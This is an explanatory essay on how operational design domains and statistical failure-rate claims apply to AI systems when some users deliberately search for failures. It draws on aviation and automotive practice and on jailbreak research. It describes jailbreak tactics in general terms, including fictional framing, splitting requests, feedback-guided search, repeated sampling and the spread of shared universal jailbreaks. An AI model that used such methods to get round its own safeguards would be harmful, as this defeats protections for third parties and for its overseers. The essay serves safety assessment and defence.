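# Defining the operating domain of an AI system when users search for its failures

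## What a domain definition promises and how testing supports it

The operating domain of an AI system is the range of conditions and inputs for which its developers claim it behaves safely. Engineers who build cars, trains and aircraft write this domain down early, because a safety claim means little unless they specify the conditions it covers. An automated shuttle bus may be safe on a dry campus road at 20 km/h and dangerous on a motorway in snow. Testers use the written description to choose what to test, and operators use it to decide when to switch the system off.

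Much of the evidence behind such claims is statistical. Engineers run the system many times under the conditions it will meet, count the failures and infer how often it will fail in service. The inference assumes that nobody picks inputs because they cause failure, but some users of public language models, the systems behind chatbots, do exactly that. Researchers and engineers disagree about what the domain definition of such a model should contain. Some would leave attackers to a separate security assessment. Others would assign attacks their own probability distribution, require correct behaviour on every input in a stated set, express the limits as the effort an attacker would need, or restrict what people may use the model for. All of these proposals modify an older practice developed for road vehicles and aircraft.

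### Safety cases and operational design domains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) explain that the environment belongs in the definition because engineers make assumptions about what can happen around the system, and usually guarantee little outside them. They mention a system that runs safely within a certain temperature range, with restrictions in high humidity. Its designers choose parts that work in that range, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves it, so someone can check during operation whether the safety claim still applies.

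The name "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), the ODD began as a loose list of the conditions under which an automated driving system should work: weather, geography, time of day, kinds of road and traffic. Aviation then adopted the term, and other fields are following. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies it to any component that contains a machine-learning model. The glossary of EASA's 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines an ODD as operating parameters together with their "range and distribution".

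EASA also distinguishes the ODD of the component from the operational domain of the whole system. The operational domain covers conditions that a pilot or an airline would recognise, such as weather and geography. The ODD restates these in the detail needed to collect training data, and may add parameters that matter only to the component. For a camera, these include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

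A domain definition has to describe how parameters depend on one another as well as the range of each. A car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. Christensen and colleagues observe that experts can often state the ranges but find many of the relations nearly impossible to write down in advance, which is one reason expert-written ODDs tend to be incomplete. They propose computing the domain from recorded data instead.

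### Takeoff as a worked example

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows how the domain narrows from an aircraft to a machine-learning component to the model inside it. An aircraft has a flight envelope, the set of permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). Suppose engineers assign the takeoff part of this envelope to a machine-learning component, which consists of a model and the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so the model's domain starts at 0 feet.

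| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Model inside the component | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |
| Component, as operated with cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |

An aircraft that takes off from an airfield at −500 feet is inside the component's domain but outside the model's. Kaakai and colleagues require that the model never receive this input, so the component has to recognise it and handle it another way, for instance by switching to an alternative function. The domains also exclude some combinations of speed and altitude whose individual values are within range. For example, they exclude Mach 0 at 15,000 feet because no runway lies at that altitude.

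The cargo row in the table may come from a mistake. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so either the designers meant to exclude them or they missed a requirement and will find out when such an aircraft flies. Other mistakes are harder to notice. If a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, the wrong value still falls inside the domain. A takeoff in much warmer air than the training data covers also falls inside it, because the definition lists altitude and speed but not temperature. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to find such gaps in testing, in review or in service, and to revise the domain each time.

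Ryan and McDermid doubt that redrawing the domain boundary is enough. People describe a domain in terms of roads, signs and fog, whereas a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions that are hard for the network may not be the ones that are hard for people. They show a photograph of street art on a building in which an image-recognition network detected a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They would rather put the effort into probing the model to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Their objection has little force for a function with two gauge readings as input, as in the takeoff example, but a great deal for a system that takes in images or text, because a boundary that is clear in human terms can still give almost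 no indication of which inputs inside it will cause failures.

### Boundary, frequencies and sampling

A domain definition can contain a boundary (which inputs count), frequencies (how often each input occurs) and an assumption about how inputs arise. The takeoff ranges are only a boundary. Kaakai and colleagues would add distributions "when relevant", and distributions are always relevant to a statistical claim.

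*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both stayed inside the boundary and made no errors, but the first would accept the system and the second would reject it. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and the accuracy is 90.7% on pictures in that proportion.

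Nobody can assign a frequency to every possible picture, so Wiesbrock divides the domain into classes and gives each class a probability. For automatic trains, the classes combine factors such as track type, signals and weather. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any sample from the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that they can hardly ever achieve this systematically and settles for the finest division they can manage.

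Software engineers call the list of frequencies an operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites work by Musa from 1993 for this idea. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the method to teams of language-model agents. It sorts their tasks into groups of similar difficulty and estimates the probability of each group from a usage log. When the log is short, the estimate is an interval, and a wider interval makes the final reliability claim less precise.

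Statistical testing assumes that inputs arrive by a process that does not depend on where the system fails. This assumption, which may be called non-strategic sampling, is usually unstated.

### The arithmetic of failure-free tests

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, set out the basic quantities. Let D be the operational profile, so that D(x) is the probability that the next input is x. Let F be the failure set, all the inputs on which the system behaves unacceptably. The probability of failure on the next input is then

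p = Σ D(x), summed over every x in F.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the same sum for a machine-learning model in an aircraft, and therefore treats a careful description of the input distribution as a key requirement on the ODD.

The formula depends on the combined probability of the inputs in F, not their number, so a system with an enormous failure set can be very reliable if its users almost never reach it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2, so by this calculation a sensible engineer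 leaves the 5,000-year faults alone.

To estimate p, testers draw inputs from D and check whether the system fails. Frankl and colleagues call this operational testing and contrast it with debug testing, in which testers look for failures to repair. Debug testing may well find more failures, but how often testers find them this way "bears no necessary relation" to how often users will encounter them in operation.

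If a system fails each operational test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to about 5% when np is 3. A system with failure probability p or worse would therefore pass 3/p tests without a failure at most one time in twenty, so testers who see such a run can claim a failure probability "below p at 95% confidence". *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the results. A claim of less than one failure in a hundred requires about 300 failure-free tests, and a claim of less than one in a million requires three million. At 99% confidence, the number of tests required rises from 3/p to 4.6/p.

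The 95% describes the testing procedure. To get the probability that this particular system is good enough, assessors must also state what they believed before testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* takes a conservative approach in which assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits them. A bound on p limits the rate of failure, so the number of failures also depends on how heavily the system is used. A service that answers ten million requests a day, with a failure probability of exactly one in a million, will fail about ten times a day.

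### What the arithmetic needs

The tests must come from the same distribution as future use, and Ladkin insists that this means exactly the same. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of input values. In this mode, it returns internal data for maintainers and routinely fails at its critical function. The operating records that a supplier gives a client usually won't include this combination. If the client's inputs differ from the recorded ones only by occasionally including it, the software will still occasionally fail, however reliable it appeared in the records.

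The draws must also be independent. Pai gives the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to look for No Entry signs. The system examines twelve successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. Suppose it misses the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more among twelve is about 1 in 20,000, which is below the target of 1 in 5,000 per taxi operation. But successive video images are nearly identical, so whatever hides the sign in one may hide it in all twelve. The chance of missing the sign would then be 1 in 10. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic, correlated sequences.

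Pai's calculation of how much test data the sign detector needs also assumes independence. To keep the measured error rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with at most one chance in a thousand of a larger gap, testers need at least 26,393 independent images. The formula holds for any distribution, provided the test images and the images the detector receives in service come from the same one.

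The system must not change after the tests. EASA's guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, not those that keep learning in service. Finally, testers must notice every failure, including those that other failures mask. Ladkin also warns about influences that nobody has listed. The developer of one product assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

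Weather and traffic come close enough to meeting these conditions for the arithmetic to be useful. Rainfall does not depend on where a car's camera works badly, and a lorry driver who cuts in does not know which angles the detector handles worst. Engineers can measure the frequencies from weather records and traffic counts, and next year's frequencies will mostly resemble last year's.

The fit is rough. Neighbouring miles share a route, weather and traffic, as Zhao points out, so testers learn much less from a thousand miles in one storm than from a thousand miles on different days. Conditions also drift, and Pai wants engineers to consider how long they expect the distribution to hold. Testers can address both problems by spreading tests over time and place and by watching for drift. Neither problem steers inputs towards the failure set. A wetter decade may raise or lower a detector's failure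 rate somewhat, but it will not select the one image in a million that the detector gets wrong.

### Language models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers then train it further to answer requests. In a public chatbot, the model receives whatever the user types, along with the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions. No instrument measures this input the way an altimeter measures altitude. An operational profile for such a service, as Zhao describes it, would need the frequencies of intents, languages, conversation histories, types of document and more. Most long conversations occur only once. Ladkin met the same difficulty with operating systems, where the full sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown practically never repeats, and judged that proving reliability from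 such records looks "close to infeasible".

Grouping the inputs makes the problem manageable, but the estimated reliability can then depend heavily on the assumed mix of groups, as with the cats and dogs. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Wording also matters within a group. Zhao reports a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of another older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A profile that records topics but ignores phrasing can therefore group inputs with very different chances of failure.

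The old method still works for a narrow service. Zhao imagines a customer-support assistant for billing disputes and proposes accepting it if the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5% at 95% confidence. By the 3/p rule, about 120 independent and representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough. Zhao states that such a claim supplements a security argument but cannot replace it.

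A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and ban users who keep making them. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Like any other component, a safeguard has a failure set, which consists of the harmful requests that get past it.

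A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel, or split it into harmless-looking parts. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so a user who finds one doesn't have to search again for each new question. Ladkin's maintenance mode similarly involves an input combination that is missing from the records and does no damage as long as nobody enters it. In a footnote, Ladkin considers a malicious insider who knows the combination and could make the critical function fail almost continually, even though the software's operating history shows no failures.

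## How users who search for failures break the sampling assumption

Statistical testing requires that inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution and that each input is drawn independently. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the text of a lecture at a security workshop, explains how attackers violate both conditions. An attacker here means any user who looks for inputs in the failure set, with or without harmful intent.

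Attackers send unusual inputs, so the system's inputs no longer come from the distribution that testers sampled. Goodfellow's example is a stop sign that researchers altered so that a vision model would misread it. Attackers can also find one input that causes a mistake and send it every time they use the system, so the inputs are no longer independent. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack", and it works even with ordinary inputs. If a classifier labels 99% of ordinary photographs correctly, an attacker who finds one of the other 1% can keep sending it.

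An attacker changes the input distribution D in the sum for the failure probability p, but leaves the failure set F unchanged. Someone who knows one input in F can send that input every time, which makes p equal to 1 for them, whatever it was in testing.

This assumes that a given input always fails or never does. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and harmful help on the next. For this reason, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises safety evaluations that sample only one output per prompt. When outputs are random, each prompt has its own probability of failure. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an attacker needs the fewest attempts on average by repeatedly sending the prompt most likely to fail. A prompt that causes a failure one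 time in ten takes ten tries on average, even if ordinary prompts fail once in a billion.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that an attacker who keeps asking has a better chance against a random defence than against a fixed version of the same defence, and calls this the "Nag Factor". Goodfellow, by contrast, counted randomness as an advantage for the defender, because a random model does not reliably repeat a mistake.

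### Searching with feedback

Suppose an ordinary prompt is equally likely to be any of a million prompts, exactly one of which makes the system fail. A user who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, so most users never will.

If a system fails on one prompt in a million, a user who searches blindly, drawing prompts from the same distribution as the tester, has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in a million tries and a 95% chance in three million. The tester also needs three million failure-free tests to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, because both are sampling at random. Random testing therefore gives some assurance against blind searchers, because a person with a few thousand tries will probably find nothing if the true rate is below one in a million.

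Feedback shortens the search. If the searcher can tell from each reply which half of the remaining candidates contains the failing prompt, as in a game of twenty questions, about 20 tries are enough to find it among a million candidates, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Real feedback is rarely this informative, but the search can succeed with much less. If each reply eliminates only a tenth of the remaining candidates, the search takes about 130 tries. If it eliminates a hundredth, the search takes about 1,400.

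When feedback lets a searcher halve the remaining candidates with each try, the number of tries needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the tested failure rate. If the developers make a one-in-a-million failure a thousand times rarer, a blind searcher needs about a billion tries instead of a million, but the searcher who halves the candidates needs only about 30 instead of 20.

A language model's replies can give an attacker a lot of feedback. A refusal may name the word that triggered it, or the model may answer half of the question. Goodfellow points out that inputs that fool one model are likely to fool others, so an attacker can also search on a private model first and try only promising candidates on the target. If failed attempts all look the same and practice on other models doesn't help, the attacker must again search without guidance. This is why Goodfellow recommends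 that security engineers choosing between two models with the same volume of errors prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find, even though random testing cannot distinguish them.

Uesato and colleagues compared blind and guided search in two simulated tasks. In one, a learned controller drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and in the other, a controller kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. The blind search drew starting conditions at random, while the guided search used a neural network to predict which ones would end in failure. The finished controllers failed too rarely to train this predictor, so they trained it on earlier, less capable versions, which failed more often and in related ways. They tested five controllers for each task. For the median driving controller, the blind search needed about 1,000 runs to find a failure and the guided search needed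 5. For the median humanoid controller, the figures were 110,000 and 33.

Training the humanoid controller took about 300,000 runs, and a blind search would have needed even more to have a 95% chance of finding a single failure. The guided search drew every starting condition from the ordinary distribution, so all the failures it found occurred under conditions within the domain. An attacker who has studied the previous version of a chatbot is in much the same position as the predictor that guided the search.

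Feedback also undermines the statistics that testers use to decide when to stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) discusses fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks for crashes or other faults. If the fuzzer doesn't use earlier results to choose inputs, its tests are i.i.d., and testers can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests. With five such behaviours after 100,000 tests, the estimate is 1 in 20,000. If no test has exposed an error, this is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next one will.

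Many fuzzers, however, choose later inputs based on what earlier ones revealed, so their chance of finding a vulnerability should rise as they run. Böhme writes that the simple estimate must then be corrected for this search, and that researchers had not yet developed such corrections for software testing. The resulting assurance would cover only attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

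In a chatbot, inputs can also depend on earlier ones in the same conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that under persistent pressure, safety fell from near-complete at the opening turns to roughly 45% by depth 11. Testing each message on its own would miss this decline. Earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the text the model reads and may make further concessions more likely, though the experiment does not show that this is the only cause.

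### Copying and moving on

In the example, the search has found one failing prompt. Suppose the searcher posts it online, and 10,000 people each send it once on the same day to the service with ten million daily requests. The usual ten or so failures become about 10,010, or one in every thousand requests. The observed failure rate is now a thousand times the tested one, although the model and its failure set haven't changed and the testers made no mistake. If only 100 people had sent the prompt, the observed rate would have been eleven times the tested rate. Because the observed rate depends almost entirely on how many people send the copied prompt, it can't be used to check whether the tested rate was right.

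This copying happened early in the history of public chatbots. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traces jailbreak prompts that usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. Some sites then packaged prompts and models together as a service. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, so counts of public posts probably miss some of the sharing.

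Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how the mixture changes, using 2023 records from a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. They assumed that half of users pick popular jailbreaks and half pick those gaining votes fastest, and simulated 3,000 attack prompts, which all came from 76 jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues added other jailbreaks from online forums and chatbot logs, trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They explain that providers train their models to resist known jailbreaks, and the successful ones then evolve. Much of the data comes from votes, so it illustrates this process better than it measures its speed on any real service. The drift was also slow enough for retraining to keep up. A detector they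 retrained every week on its own labels missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks, while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. But they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it.

Goodfellow observes that if attackers have to commit first, defenders can train on the attacks and usually win. With public chatbots, the developers move first by releasing a model, and attackers then respond to it. When the developers fix a popular exploit, they remove some inputs from the failure set, and the people who were using those inputs look for others that remain in it. In *An Investigation of Scientific Principles Involved in Software Security Engineering*, Vouk and Williams (2012) describe this in software reliability terms as attacks changing a product's operational profile.

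Goodfellow describes a defence that made an image classifier more accurate under attack but less accurate on ordinary images. It was worth installing only if attacks made up more than about 7.1% of the inputs. That calculation treats the share of attacks as fixed, but Goodfellow notes that more vulnerable models may attract more of them. Suppose attacks make up 10% of the inputs to the undefended classifier, so engineers install the defence. If attackers then lose interest and the share falls to 3%, the same calculation favours removing the defence, even though the defence caused the drop.

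Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a notation for such cases. They write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training sets, and D(θ) for the distribution that arises once people use that model. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest and thereby raises the risk. Applied to the failure probability, the notation gives

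p(θ) = Σ D(θ)(x), summed over every x in F(θ).

Both D and F now depend on the model. Testers who run a new model on inputs from last month's logs combine the new F with the old D, so the sum they estimate may never occur in practice.

Collecting new logs after each release does not solve the problem, because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, retraining a model for the new distribution shifts the distribution again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining does converge under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the distribution. A patch for a popular jailbreak could easily violate this condition, since a slight change to the model may send thousands of people to a different prompt. Their framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. But attackers learn, so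 an unmodified chatbot may face quite different inputs in December than in June.

### Which claims survive

Some of what developers established before release remains true when users search for failures. A boundary that lists languages, tasks and input lengths stays correct whoever sends the inputs. A failure rate for ordinary users can also remain accurate if engineers can identify a representative sample of ordinary requests and attackers cannot influence what those requests contain. The second condition fails when a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page that an attacker wrote.

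Testers can search for failures themselves and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues knew how much more often their search selected each starting condition than ordinary use would, so they gave each failure a correspondingly smaller weight. They needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid controller's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence. Engineers cannot correct a public service's logs this way, because attackers don't report how they chose their inputs.

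Engineers cannot estimate one overall failure rate for ordinary users and attackers together. They would need to know how many requests will be attacks and how often these will succeed, and both depend on what attackers learn after release. Brown and Cox (2011) make a similar argument about terrorism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argue that methods developed for engineered systems do not adequately handle people who research their options before they act. They add that a defender's estimate of where an attack is likely can even be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it. For example, if a company announces that hardly anyone attacks its chatbot in Welsh, and therefore tests it less in Welsh, attackers can use the announcement to choose Welsh. Other analysts defend the traditional methods, including Ezell and colleagues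 (cited by Rios and Rios Insua), who would continue to use event trees, diagrams that assign a probability to each step of an attack.

Confidence bounds from random tests do not bound what attackers can achieve. Three million failure-free tests limit the probability of failure under the distribution that produced the tests, but not how many failing prompts exist or how hard they are to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. The paper adds that testers can often estimate average performance from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, but that such sampling does not work for the worst case.

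An average over attacked inputs has the same problem as an average over ordinary ones. Researchers often report "robust accuracy", the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker makes small changes to them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack, which are the ones an attacker would choose. The failure probability is zero under every possible distribution only if the failure set is empty, and no number of random tests can show that it is.

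Rare faults can also become likely when users search for them. If somebody could make money from one of IBM's 5,000-year faults, it might appear next week and every day after that. So a model's good record in everyday use is weak evidence that it is safe when users search for failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between looking safe in casual use and being safe in adversarial use "remains wide".

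The lower the failure rate a developer claims, the larger the factor by which users who search for failures can exceed it. An attacker who succeeds every time has a failure rate ten times the claimed one if the claim is that one ordinary prompt in ten fails, and a million times the claimed one if the claim is one in a million.

### Why checking the boundary is not enough

Chatbot developers could try to detect attacks as inputs from outside the domain and refuse them, as the aircraft component does with takeoffs from below sea level. This can work when an attack looks unusual. For example, some automated methods add long suffixes to a request, and Piet and colleagues found that these differ substantially from the human-written jailbreaks in their data. A developer can exclude such text with little effect on ordinary users.

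Many hostile prompts, however, look like ordinary language. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compares jailbreak attempts with other conversations on twelve measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text is. It uses about 104,000 conversations from a collection of 2.2 million, which includes some from hacking events where participants tried to break chatbots. It measures differences with a statistic that is 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 or −1 when they do not overlap at all. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference between jailbreaks and normal conversations was in length, at 0.20.

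The study's weak point is how it identifies jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the replies as toxic too. A polite request for a dangerous recipe would therefore count as normal, and an insult might count as an attack. The finding still counts against using complexity to recognise hostile prompts. Creo and colleagues also conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and dispute that there is an escalating arms race. That is compatible with the drift that Piet and colleagues found, because a new jailbreak can replace an old one without being more complicated.

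Boundary checks miss failures even when nobody is attacking. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The model can get an image wrong even when the image satisfies every condition in the ODD and resembles the training data. The paper therefore recommends an additional monitor that checks the model's outputs and internal activity for signs of error. If that monitor is also a learned component, it will also fail on some inputs.

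Developers cannot reliably exclude hostile prompts by limiting the domain to requests made in good faith. A chemistry student and a poisoner may type exactly the same question, and a rule based only on the input cannot separate them. Where the wording does differ, the system needs a classifier to judge it, and attackers will look for wordings that the classifier misjudges.

### Surprises without an attacker

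Engineers of physical systems may reply that the i.i.d. assumption was never quite true for them either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) supports this. Some events on the road are individually rare but together too common to ignore. The world also changes. Electric scooters appeared after engineers had assembled many of their image collections, and a detector trained on those images would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. A failure rate measured before scooters arrived may be as wrong as one measured before a jailbreak spread.

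After engineers photograph scooters, retrain the detector and measure again, the new measurement stays useful until the streets change again, because scooter riders don't respond by searching for an outfit that the new detector misses. Attackers might search for new failures in this way, so a measurement may stay useful only until they react.

In *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) contrast gremlins with hard intruders. A gremlin, the imaginary creature that airmen blamed for unexplained breakdowns, can strike any component but has no aim. A hard intruder is a skilled and well-resourced person who designs a fault to match the assumptions behind the system. Suppose three identical computers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same day is one in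 a billion. But an intruder who finds a flaw in one computer can use it on all three. McDermott and colleagues write that fault-tolerance engineers consider such behaviour "so unusual as to be practically impossible", and the design does not account for it.

Some misuse is compatible with the sampling assumption. A bored teenager who types rude words at random, ignores the replies and tells nobody can be treated as a random source of inputs. But users can also search for ways past a safeguard without meaning any harm. A chatbot user whose harmless request is refused may reword it until it gets through, then share the wording with friends. Removing every malicious user would therefore not fully restore the sampling assumption.

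The assumption is also reasonable when nobody gains from a failure. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, even though researchers often cite altered road signs as an example of an attack. Abrecht and colleagues assume that people use the car as intended, which is plausible when anyone misusing it would be sitting inside. But a chatbot user who extracts forbidden instructions gets what they wanted, and any harm usually falls on someone else.

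## Keep the distribution for ordinary use and assess attackers separately

When some users search for failures, engineers can still claim a failure rate for everyone else. This is established practice in safety engineering, where engineers write one argument about accidents, based on how often each condition occurs, and another about deliberate interference. For a chatbot, they would keep the distribution of ordinary requests as the domain definition and leave jailbreaks to a security assessment.

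### The case for two arguments

Accidents and attacks require different evidence. To show that a runway detector copes with fog, engineers measure how often fog occurs and how often the detector fails in it. To show that it resists sabotage, they need to know who could reach the camera or the training data, what those people could do and which defences would stop them.

Engineers also need the domain definition during development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) requires it to contain both the ranges and the distributions of the operating parameters. Engineers use these to check that the training data is representative, to estimate how well the model will handle new inputs and to decide what the component should do outside its domain. If the definition had to include attacks, they would need to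 know, for example, how often somebody repaints runway markings to fool the detector. No records show this, and an invented figure would distort both the training data and the measured failure rate.

The evidence also goes out of date at different speeds. Weather records stay useful for years, but a new jailbreak can make evidence about attackers outdated overnight. If a single claim covered both ordinary use and attacks, each new attack would invalidate the whole claim, even though the weather evidence still held.

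Finally, ordinary failures harm people even when there is no attacker. A parent may ask a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child and be told the wrong dose. Developers who stopped measuring the ordinary failure rate because it leaves out attackers would not know how often such errors happen, or whether the latest version had made them more common.

### How aviation separates safety from security

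In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for a safety assessment and an information security assessment of every component that contains a machine-learning model. Under the safety assessment, failures with worse effects must be less likely. For conventional aviation software, engineers calculate failure probabilities for the hardware but not for the program itself, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep programming errors rare. For a learned model, however, where the assessment is quantitative, they should use the model's measured performance to make a conservative estimate of how likely each type of failure is. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is still hard.

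The security assessment has three objectives. Applicants identify the security risks that could affect safety, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the measures work. EASA suggests that they consider three kinds of attack:

- In an evasion attack, someone makes small changes to an input that cause a large change in the output.
- In a poisoning attack, someone alters data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.
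- In an oracle attack, someone sends a series of carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks or to copy the model.

The three objectives require applicants to test and review their defences until the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to estimate the probability of an attack. EASA admits that no protective measure has proved effective in all cases, and that the protection of a learned component may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely even under unforeseen attacks.

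The two assessments are connected because a security risk counts only if it could affect safety, but neither can replace the other. Applicants also cannot make up for gaps in either one by adding protective features elsewhere in the aircraft. EASA allows this only for gaps in explaining the model or in assuring how it learned.

EASA's later proposals keep this structure. In November 2025 it published draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Those requirements include resistance to poisoned training data and to inputs crafted to cause mistakes. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the guidance in June, adding further AI techniques and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters,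 every application must still go through the full safety, security and ethics assessments, while the depth of the other work depends on how critical the application is.

Monitoring after release separates ordinary use from attacks less strictly. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". EASA also suggests, under a single heading, that authorities ask how an applicant will detect data drift, cyber threats and misuse. Grouping them makes sense because any of them may first appear as an unexplained rise in errors.

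European standards bodies also treat security as a subject of its own. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft open for public comment from May to July 2026, covers only the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. But the European Commission's AI Office (2025) told organisations in a slide presentation to treat cybersecurity as an integral part of developing an AI system, "not a separate domain". The two positions are largely compatible, because one team can design the whole system and still write separate arguments about accidents and attacks. The designers do have to work together, since a defence against attackers can change how the system treats everyone else.

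### Malfunction, misuse and attack on the road

Car engineers divide hazards by their cause, and three international standards share the work.

| Cause of the hazard | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A part or program malfunctions | A memory fault disables the brake controller | ISO 26262 |
| The system works as designed, but the design is not good enough | A camera fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky | ISO 21448 |
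| The driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way | A driver trusts lane-keeping assistance too much and reads a newspaper | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody attacks the system | An intruder sends false commands through the car's mobile connection | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Statistical claims about a learned component mostly belong under ISO 21448, which covers failures that happen even though nothing has broken. Engineers who follow this standard look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including foreseeable driver mistakes. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they instead list what an attacker might want to damage or control, trace the possible routes to it, and rate how feasible each route is.

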